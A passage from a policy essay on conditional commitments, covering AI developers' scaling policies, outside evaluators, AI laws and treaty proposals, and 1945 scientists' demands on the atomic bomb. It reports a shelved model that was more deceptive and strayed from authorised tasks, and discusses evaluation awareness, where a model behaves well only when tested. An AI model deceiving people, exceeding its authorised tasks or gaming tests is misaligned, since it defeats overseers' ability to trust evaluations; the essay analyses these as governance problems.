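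An if-then commitment is a conditional demand with a trigger added. If a model has a certain capability, the developer will not deploy it unless certain safeguards are in place. Someone has to judge both the capability and the safeguards, whereas the 1945 petition needed a judge only for its condition. Until a model has the capability, the developer has to do little more than test for it. Karnofsky hoped that this would appeal both to people who thought the danger was close and to people who thought it would never come. A developer can also sign years before it learns what it will have to give up to keep the promise.

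The ideal test would be to give amateurs the model and some laboratory equipment and see how many built a weapon. Since nobody can run that experiment, developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. In one of them, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model succeeded, the developer should assume that it might well have the dangerous capability, because no better test would be left.

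His second paper sketches six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two cyberattacks, one mass persuasion, and one the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. He looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold back companies that were racing for large profits. He thought regulators might be able to take over in about two years, once developers had learned which tests and safeguards were practical. He accepted that, until then, a promise might need an "escape clause" that let a developer stop complying if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model.

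### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. In 2024 sixteen companies agreed to write their own. They promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company. The 2025 version committed it to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it could not show that the model was safely below that threshold. In May 2025, the company could no longer make a strong case that its newest models would be of little help to someone making a biological weapon, though it could not show that they were dangerous either. It therefore applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions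 and answers.

Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop those filters, so the commitment probably changed what the company did. But some other companies built similar filters, and Anthropic might eventually have done so without a policy. In the same month, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, which it called a minor revision. Its explanation was reasonable, since the main danger was that many users would get round the filters, not that an employee would steal the model, but it still loosened the rule in the month the rule first applied.

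The larger change came on 24 February 2026, three days before the Pentagon's deadline. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update. The third version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
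| If the required safeguards are missing | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | On the safeguards recommended for the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| If rivals are less careful | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
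| Anthropic's plans for new safeguards | Requirements for training and releasing more capable models | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee | The same two people, but the board and an outside trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on the risks rivals pose |

Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them well enough, though it thought this would rarely be necessary.

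Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that governments had been slow to act. It added that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. For example, RAND, a research institute, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

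That last argument is strong, but it was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It had kept the commitment while the safeguards were manageable, and rewrote it before reaching the levels where they might not be. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think this broke its word. In its defence, Anthropic announced the change openly, and the old policy had included a footnote on lowering the safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. People who had relied on the main text could still fairly feel misled.

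Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. In the first, it is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is two months behind, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards. A halt would probably matter most in this situation. Like the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed on the hydrogen bomb, the promise depends on what a rival does, but here a single reckless rival is enough to release everyone from it.

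### Crossing the research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was the first to be tested under the new policy. In 2025 the threshold was two years of progress in a single year, which the company put at a 1,000-fold gain. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, that better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training added a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 35 times a year. Two years of progress would be 35 × 35, which the company rounded to 1,000.

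In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic replaced the number with a comparison. A model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic changed the definition again in April and July. Under the July definition, AI tools that only made up for a slowdown with other causes would not cross the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its notes to the July version that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

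In August, Anthropic reported that its progress had accelerated by a factor of less than 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the private version of that report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

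On 10 November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model met the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. The filing may have been the natural place for the statement, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in such a document but often faces only criticism for misdescribing its own safety policy.

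The policy's plans for this threshold include keeping comprehensive records of AI development, having AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and doing ambitious research on security, but none of these requires a halt. Anthropic thinks such models also need other safeguards, including protection against thieves backed by leading states. It recommends these to the industry but has not promised to adopt them alone. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

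Public goals can still lead developers to complete safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its own filters, almost three months early. But a developer is most likely to meet such a goal when the work doesn't delay a product.

### OpenAI's escape clause and a shelved model

OpenAI's 2023 policy barred it from deploying a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from developing one further if the risk remained above "high". When OpenAI revised the policy in April 2025, it added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to announce any such change, to check first that the risks had really shifted, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These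 limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had respected them.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters report citing The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI wrote in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

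This is the clearest case so far of a leading developer giving up a planned release because of a failed safety test. But OpenAI set the standard itself, and commercial caution might have led to the same decision, since customers would not want an agent that deceives them or strays from its task. The reports also describe misbehaviour rather than the kind of dangerous capability that triggers an if-then commitment. The delay was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Even so, someone at the company had the authority to stop a launch and used it, and no one at the Met Lab had comparable authority.

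### What the laws enforce

Karnofsky's hope for regulation has partly come true. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks. The American laws also require them to publish these documents.

| Law | What developers must do | Whether they may change their framework | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes, if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
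| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
| The EU's AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks. Developers that sign the code also promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable | Yes, but signatories must send the new version to the EU's AI Office | The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and can have a model withdrawn |

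The two American laws require a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but let the developer decide most of its content. If Anthropic's promise to pause had been in a framework covered by SB 53, the company could have removed it in February 2026 by publishing the new text and explaining the change. Anthropic did not need to do even that, because it complies with these laws through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Only the European law gives a regulator real power over whether a model stays on the market. New York's legislature first passed a bill forbidding the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

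These laws also constrain companies, not governments. California cannot tell the Pentagon how to use a model, and the EU's law does not cover military or national security uses. These laws would not have helped Anthropic in its dispute with Hegseth.

A federal law could weaken the state ones. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would have let the government block a model only by proving in court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic said the wording on state law was imprecise and that it would rewrite it. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that AI's risks depend partly on whether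 developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong", and proposed principles for legislation. The words "or required" are important, because the record of Anthropic's own policy shows how much can change when holding back is voluntary.

### Who checks the developers

Under every version of Anthropic's policy, the company's own executives have made the final decision about risk, but outsiders can now comment on their reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards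 or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A reviewer who says this in public does part of a judge's job. But Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only small changes in response to its comments. The reviewers expected different terms in future. The arrangement did not require Anthropic to act on an unfavourable verdict.

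METR had much better access for its November review, including extensive private data. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic declared that it had met the research threshold. METR may have made the declaration harder to put off, but it does not seem to have caused it. Anthropic had already told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it based its decision on forecasts.

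Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators such as METR work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The comparison with banks does fail in one respect, because a bank cannot tell its supervisor to leave. But Gyges goes too far in saying the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has published findings that embarrassed its host. METR can tell the public whether a condition holds, but for now it cannot make a developer stop.

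### Demands addressed to governments

Other campaigners have gone to governments directly. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They urged governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026, and wanted the limits to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Unlike most of the scientists of 1945, they set a deadline. But the short text left governments to choose the red lines, so a government could claim to have met the demand by agreeing to one trivial limit. It also attached no consequence to missing the deadline.

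In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. They wanted the ban "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Like Szilard's "unless", "not lifted before" sets necessary conditions, so a government could keep the ban even if both were met.

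A third proposal applies the if-then form to states. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had recommended if-then commitments in a 2024 article in *Science*, and later that year the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Countries that joined, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The AI safety institutes that several governments have set up would decide when that had happened. A developer could continue if it proved to a regulator that the risk of losing control was below some limit, such as 0.002 per cent a year, a figure the proposal takes from nuclear reactor safety.

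The treaty proposal is the most complete of the three because it names judges, but they work for the governments they would restrain. The United States showed why this matters in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new emphasis on competitiveness. The numerical limit has the same problem as the Manhattan Project's figure of three in a million, since nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a new kind of AI will escape control. The proposal also includes few consequences for violations. It relies on members' interest in checking up on one another, which would help detect a violation but would not by itself stop one.

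### How governments have responded

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the closest response in Congress to the superintelligence statement. As Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes it, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill, which has not become law, would give the statement's demand legal force and an agency to administer it. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would apply to much of what Anthropic told investors it expects to do, so the company's filing may have made it more urgent and harder to pass.

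The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 came less than two months before the red lines deadline. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

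Under the Paris Call as it stands, a signatory that trained a dangerous model without safeguards could say that outside testing had not been appropriate. The Call might lead to something stronger, but by early December governments had not agreed on the international red lines that the campaigners wanted. If officials start to cite the Paris Call as their answer to that demand, that will be substituted compliance, because they will have offered a promise to share information instead of a limit.

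### A worked redraft

The superintelligence statement is useful to redraft because it is short and already conditional. It has two of the five parts of a complete demand, the forbidden decision and the condition, but lacks an addressee, a judge and any backing.

| Part | The statement of October 2025 | A possible redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | None named | The US Congress, which is to pass a law by 1 October 2027 |
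| Forbidden decision | Developing superintelligence | Starting to train a model that could replace a leading developer's whole research staff |
| Condition | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | Seven of nine experts find that the developer can control the model, and Congress then votes to allow the training |
| Judge | None named | A panel chosen by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and then Congress |
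| Backing | None | A court order, a fine and a ban on federal spending |

The law itself could read:

> No company or federal agency may begin training an AI model that could do the work of a leading developer's whole research staff unless Congress votes to allow it. Before Congress votes, nine experts with no financial interest in any AI developer must examine the plan and publish their finding within 120 days. If fewer than seven find that the developer can keep the model under control, or the experts miss the deadline, the ban stands for another year. Any state attorney general may ask a federal court to stop training that breaks this rule. No agency may pay for such training, and a company that carries it out must forfeit one tenth of its annual revenue.

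Suppose a company applies on 1 March 2028. The experts have until 29 June. Six are satisfied and three are not, so the ban stands, and the company can apply again a year later. The law also covers the Department of War, and its Secretary cannot meet the condition by declaring it met, as Truman could have done in 1945. If he wants the model sooner, he would have to ask Congress to change the law, and its members would have to vote in public.

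The redraft forbids a model that could replace a research staff, a step before superintelligence, because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. Such a model is also easier to describe, and Anthropic already uses a similar definition in its policy. The experts' vote replaces "broad scientific consensus" because a determined official could always claim that a consensus existed, and a determined opponent could always deny it. The vote in Congress is a poor measure of public support, but nobody can dispute the result afterwards.

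Several problems remain. Seven out of nine is an arbitrary threshold, and the panel's decisions would depend heavily on how the National Academies picked its members. A later Congress could repeal the law or vote without waiting for the experts. A president might also claim emergency powers to override it, as NNSA planners think a president could for nuclear testing. The most serious problem is that the law would not restrain other countries. An exception for foreign rivals would give officials who wanted the model a reason to find a rival, so it seems better to leave the exception out and make them argue their case before Congress.

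All of this backing comes from the law, so it does not help to get the law passed. To press Congress to pass it, the signers would need something to withhold. Those who work for AI companies could add a pledge to stop working on such models if Congress has not acted by 1 October 2027. As with weapons scientists, their threat would be most effective while the models are unfinished.

### Gaming the trigger, or reaching it too late

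Critics of precise triggers worry that developers will learn to stay just below them. A company could train a model in several stages that each looked too small to count, or it could test the model half-heartedly. Weak testing can also be unintentional. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. These lapses were minor, and the company disclosed them itself, but they show how easily a developer can adjust a test that it designs and grades itself.

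A model might also distort its own results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. A model that behaved well only during tests would pass them and still be dangerous. Missiles had no such ability, which is one reason a missed intercept was such good evidence in the debate over missile defence.

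A vaguer rule would not solve these problems. Anthropic's research threshold became less precise between 2025 and 2026, which led to a dispute over whether 1.97 was close enough to 2, and then to a declaration based on forecasts that outsiders cannot fully check. It would be better to let the judge act on the purpose of the rule as well as its wording. The redraft could let the experts examine any large training run they found suspicious, even if the developer had not applied. That would make it riskier for developers to stay just below the line, but it would also give the experts more discretion and companies more to complain about.

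The objection about timing is harder to meet, because tests measure models that already exist. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models helped people with biological work, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company also told investors that it had previously identified a significant acceleration in its research only after it had happened. Karnofsky's buffer helps if progress is steady, because the safeguards start before the model reaches the tripwire. If progress is speeding up, a buffer that once gave a developer a year to prepare might give it only a few weeks.

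Setting the trigger earlier and making the developer prove that its model is safe is the obvious remedy, but it will often cause false alarms, and each one costs money and strengthens the case for relaxing the rule. Anthropic had some of this trouble with its biological threshold. It added safeguards as a precaution, then found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same. A law would survive false alarms better than a company's policy does, because the people who have to pay for it can't change it on their own.

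Automating research weakens demands that rely on scientists' refusal to work, because a developer whose model can replace its whole research staff loses little if they walk out. Anthropic says that AI is already accelerating its research, so its employees' leverage may be shrinking well before any test shows that the threshold has been crossed. Employees who want to set their own conditions should do so while the company still needs them.

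## Whether experts should be able to bind a government

Scientists who can stop a project by leaving it may be able to bind a government, but that does not show they should. A government might reasonably object to a condition it did not choose, even a wise one. This argument goes back to two reports that physicists sent to Washington five days apart in June 1945.

### From knowing to constraining

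The case for letting a weapon's makers bind the state runs roughly as follows:

1. The makers know of dangers that other people do not.
2. Secrecy keeps the public from judging those dangers.
3. People who build a thing share responsibility for how others use it.
4. So the makers' conditions should constrain the state.

The preamble to the Franck Report contains versions of steps 1 to 3. Franck and colleagues called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind did not know about. They wrote that scientists could once disclaim direct responsibility for the use of their discoveries, but that nuclear power was too dangerous for that. Their conclusion was more modest than step 4. They claimed only a duty to offer suggestions and to urge the government to study the problem, and did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy. Getting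 from that duty to a right to constrain the state requires a further argument.

The bomb's makers knew more than the public, but their knowledge was patchy. Franck's group expected that in ten years an atomic bomb might have the effect of 20,000 tons of TNT, but the test in New Mexico roughly matched that figure five weeks later. Their forecast of the arms race was better. They guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years after Hiroshima. But that forecast was mostly about laboratories and ore, which physicists understand. A diplomat might have been better at predicting how foreign governments would react to a surprise attack.

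A weapon's makers also have a stake in the result. Thorpe (2006), in *Oppenheimer*, quotes a letter in which Szilard told Oppenheimer that people who had worked so hard to get the bombs ready "will naturally lean towards wanting that they should be used". If so, the people who knew the weapon best were poorly placed to judge it. This bias would favour use, so a maker's warning arguably deserves more weight than a maker's reassurance. That argument seems right for Los Alamos but helps the Chicago group less, since they had already finished most of their work.

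In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) argued that because secrecy kept the American people from knowing what choice they faced, the project's scientists were "a sample of the population" and the only people who could form an opinion. They were a poor sample, because the project had recruited them for their technical skill. Twelve Chicagoans picked at random and given security clearances would have better represented the public on whether to destroy a foreign city. Franck's group tried to infer the public's view from polls in which Americans disapproved of using poison gas even if it would shorten the war against Japan. They thought an informed public might feel the same about the bomb, but admitted that people have a partly irrational horror of gas, which weakens the comparison.

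Edward Teller wanted to end the secrecy instead. When Szilard asked him to help with the petition, he wrote in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945) that "the accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" should not give scientists a voice in its use. He thought that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, and that scientists could pass it on only by making the facts known. He expected the government to allow this once the military situation permitted. Meanwhile, he wrote, "actual combat use might even be the best thing", because it might convince everybody that the next war would be fatal.

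But people who learn about a bomb from its first use have no say in that use, which Szilard wanted to stop. The secrecy also ended less smoothly than Teller expected. In September 1945, with the war over, almost all the civilian scientists at Los Alamos signed a public statement on the bomb's power and the need for international control. According to Thorpe, Oppenheimer passed it to the War Department, which classified it. The physicist Robert Wilson then wrote his own version and mailed it to *The New York Times*, which put it on the front page. Wilson later called this a serious violation of security.

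In his covering letter, Szilard also argues that the scientists had a responsibility to protest. Many of his colleagues blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, although those Germans could have been killed for it. The scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure, so they had less excuse for silence. This is a good argument for a duty to protest, but it does not show that a protester should get his way. Nobody would blame a German who protested but failed to stop the war.

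In 1945 Teller told Szilard that if the moral objections convinced him, he would quit working but would hardly start protesting. (Wellerstein's 2012 *Martian perspectives* has "keep working" where Atomic Archive has "quit working". "Quit" makes better sense because Teller had just written that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work.) In his 2001 memoirs, Teller concluded that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility and Oppenheimer right that they knew too little about politics. He thought the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent Truman the plan. Wellerstein points out that the project put no technical effort into making such a demonstration look realistic.

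Teller's afterthought is probably the best use of the responsibility argument. The bomb's makers could have given Truman an option that only they could design, and he would still have been free to reject it.

### "No claim to special competence"

The Scientific Panel's report of 16 June 1945 is the classic statement of the opposing view. Compton and his colleagues wrote that "as scientific men" they had "no proprietary rights" over the uses of atomic energy and "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems it raised. Oppenheimer later said more bluntly that they "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan".

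He was right about that, but the disclaimer comes just after a recommendation of direct military use. If the four physicists lacked the competence to advise against bombing Japan, they also lacked it when they advised in favour. They also wrote that they were among the few citizens who had been able to think carefully about these problems, which is close to what Franck's group had said of itself. So the two groups agreed about how much authority scientists have, but disagreed about what to do.

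Thorpe regards the Panel as a rubber stamp that gave the bombings an "aura of rationality". He argues that scientists who confine themselves to technical questions become easier for the state to use. The sociologist Max Weber wanted scientists to leave ultimate values alone, partly to protect science from politics. Thorpe answers by quoting the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who wrote that "neutrality is only real where you have the power to repel interference". Thorpe's remedy is for scientists to take part in public debate as members of civil society, which falls well short of a veto.

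It is also hard to confine an adviser to technical questions. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission examined whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb came up. Time's *A Matter of Character* quotes the board that heard the case, which was concerned that he "may have departed his role as scientific adviser" by using his influence on matters that went beyond technical judgement. Time reported that his lawyers asked whether a scientist now had to guarantee that his views were "unaffected by his heart and his spirit". No one could honestly give that guarantee, but an adviser can distinguish technical findings from moral objections, as the 1949 advisers roughly did by putting their moral objections in annexes.

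Another objection is that experts disagree. The Panel reported that its colleagues' opinions were "not unanimous" and ranged from a purely technical demonstration to whatever attack would best induce surrender. A state given incompatible conditions cannot meet them all, and it can pick the expert it likes, as Adenauer's party did with Pascual Jordan. But the Panel explained that the scientists disagreed because some mainly wanted to outlaw this weapon, while others cared more about preventing war. More physics would not have settled that disagreement about aims. Where experts share an aim but disagree about a risk, a law can allow for their disagreement, as the redrafted superintelligence statement did with its seven votes out of nine.

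The complaint that nobody elected the scientists is more serious. Thomas Murray, a member of the commission, put it most fairly in his opinion on the Oppenheimer case, published in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1954). He wrote that Oppenheimer's moral views carried "no special authority", but thought Oppenheimer had been quite right to give moral reasons, because "the scientist is a man before he is a technician". He did not think intellectual freedom included permission "to block established governmental policies" against the judgement of those responsible for them. Murray still voted against Oppenheimer, for breaking security rules about his associations. The lawyer Roger Robb, who led the case against Oppenheimer, gave scientists a smaller role. According to Physics World's *What the movie Oppenheimer can teach today’s politicians about scientific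 advice*, he believed that scientists develop tools and politicians use them.

Murray's principle needs a qualification, because judges regularly block government policies, and in many countries they are unelected. People accept this because a constitution or statute gives judges the power, and elected representatives can change the law. Experts' power to bind a government would be just as legitimate if it came from a constitution or statute, but not if they simply took it.

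The remaining argument, which Hegseth used against Anthropic, is that a democracy must control its own weapons. It assumes that voters control them now. According to van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, the executive, usually one person, decides whether to launch in every nuclear-armed state for which information is accessible. The usual defence is that there might be only minutes to respond to incoming missiles, but that does not apply to striking first. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets attacked Europe. In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), Robert Dahl complained that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic policy. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, a small group of military, scientific and bureaucratic experts makes the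 day-to-day policy in every nuclear-armed state. So experts already have a good deal of power over these weapons, though they are not the experts who set conditions.

This does not mean that the dissenting experts should take over. Van Buuren wants more public control of nuclear policy but doubts there can ever be enough. Dahl called the alternative rule by guardians, an elite that would need technical skill, moral knowledge and the will to pursue the public good. A physics degree certifies only technical skill. Dahl also thought that guardianship conflicts with political equality, a point Kennette Benedict takes up in a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*.

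### Reporting, choosing and stopping

Much of this dispute treats expert authority as a single thing, when it includes at least three powers:

- **Reporting** is saying whether a condition holds.
- **Choosing** is deciding what the condition should be.
- **Stopping** is preventing the decision while the condition is unmet.

In July 1945 Szilard and the other petitioners only proposed a condition, and left the other two powers to Truman.

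The special knowledge of scientists who build a weapon is a good reason to let them report. Secrecy and shared responsibility are reasons to let them propose a condition, since they may be the only people who see the need for one. None of these reasons gives them a right to stop the government, beyond refusing to do their own share of the work. Nobody elected them, which is a strong objection to letting them stop the government but a weak objection to letting them report, because people don't expect to vote on technical questions such as whether a valve leaks.

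Pielke would have committees of experts do the reporting, since any individual has biases. He accepts that scientists may also campaign for a particular choice, provided they do it openly. He is most critical of the "stealth issue advocate", who passes off a political preference as a scientific finding. Sheila Jasanoff, who reviewed his book in American Scientist (2008), argues that collecting information already involves values and should be accountable to the public. She is also more willing than Pielke to let experts narrow a government's choices. Her example is the Warnock report of 1984, in which a committee proposed that British researchers be allowed to experiment on human embryos only up to the age of 14 days. People who disagreed deeply about embryos could accept this limit, and Parliament later gave it legal force.

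### A shell and a submarine hunter

Suppose a legislature forbids the army from issuing a new artillery shell unless the chance that it explodes when dropped is below 1 in 1,000. Engineers at a public laboratory must say whether the shell passes. They drop 3,000 shells, and none explodes.

If the true chance of an explosion on each drop were p, the probability of seeing none in 3,000 drops would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 1/1,000, this is just under 5 per cent. An engineer who wants to be 95 per cent confident can therefore pass the shell, but one who wants to be 99 per cent confident would need about 4,600 drops without an explosion. The law does not specify a confidence level, so the engineers, who were only supposed to report, end up choosing part of the condition. This is a small example of Jasanoff's complaint. The legislature can easily fix it in this case by writing the confidence level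 into the law.

Suppose the legislature sets the threshold at 99 per cent and the engineers report that the shell has not passed. The army must then keep the shell in storage. The engineers' finding binds the government, but only because the legislature gave it legal effect, and the legislature can change that effect or the threshold. If the defence minister suspects that the engineers' discomfort with artillery influenced their finding, another laboratory can repeat the drop tests, much as rival laboratories already challenge the weapons directors' yearly assessments.

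Now suppose only one firm can build a drone that hunts submarines. It will sell the drone only if the navy promises to keep it in home waters, and the firm will decide whether the navy has broken the promise. This firm chooses the condition, reports on whether the navy has met it, and can stop the navy by withholding parts.

The condition may well be wise. A drone on the high seas might corner another country's missile submarine and start a war, and the firm's engineers may understand that risk better than the admirals do. But the firm has power because it is the only supplier, and it could use the same power to demand that the navy escort its cargo ships. Van Buuren counts pressure from outside groups as democratic if their power is somewhat proportional to the share of the population they represent, and a company board represents hardly anyone.

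If the firm is the only supplier, its refusal to sell settles national policy. The firm could answer that it is only declining to sell, as Rotblat only declined to go on working, but that would be a good answer only if the government had several other suppliers.

Some historical evidence suggests that this kind of power depends on expertise being scarce. Sarah Bridger's *Scientists at War*, as reviewed by Hymans (2016), credits elite American scientists with an ethic of responsibility and real influence. In her account, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, was crucial to the 1963 test ban. By the 1980s that influence had almost gone, and she suggests that one reason was the spread of defence research to other universities and new companies. Hymans is not entirely convinced, and thinks professors may have lost power in Washington because they had already lost it to administrators at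 their own universities. On either explanation, they lost influence for reasons unrelated to the quality of their advice. Bridger's history supports listening to scientists, but the kind of influence Wiesner had did not amount to a veto.

The drone firm would have a better case if it published its reasons, asked the legislature to write the limit into law, and let an outside body report on whether the navy complied. It could fairly refuse to sell while the legislature considered the limit. If the legislature then voted to allow patrols on the high seas, the firm's engineers could still resign, but the state would have good grounds to pay for a second supplier or compel the sale.

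Neither example covers a weapon that the legislature has not heard of. Few members of Congress knew about the atomic bomb in 1945, so Congress could not have set a threshold for it or debated the scientists' terms. The makers of a secret weapon have the strongest claim to stop its use, because hardly anyone else can object. But that claim only justifies making the state wait until the people with the authority to decide know what they are deciding. Franck's group asked for something close to this when it said that an attack on Japan should depend on the approval of the wartime allies and the American public. Seeking that approval would have deprived the Army of surprise.
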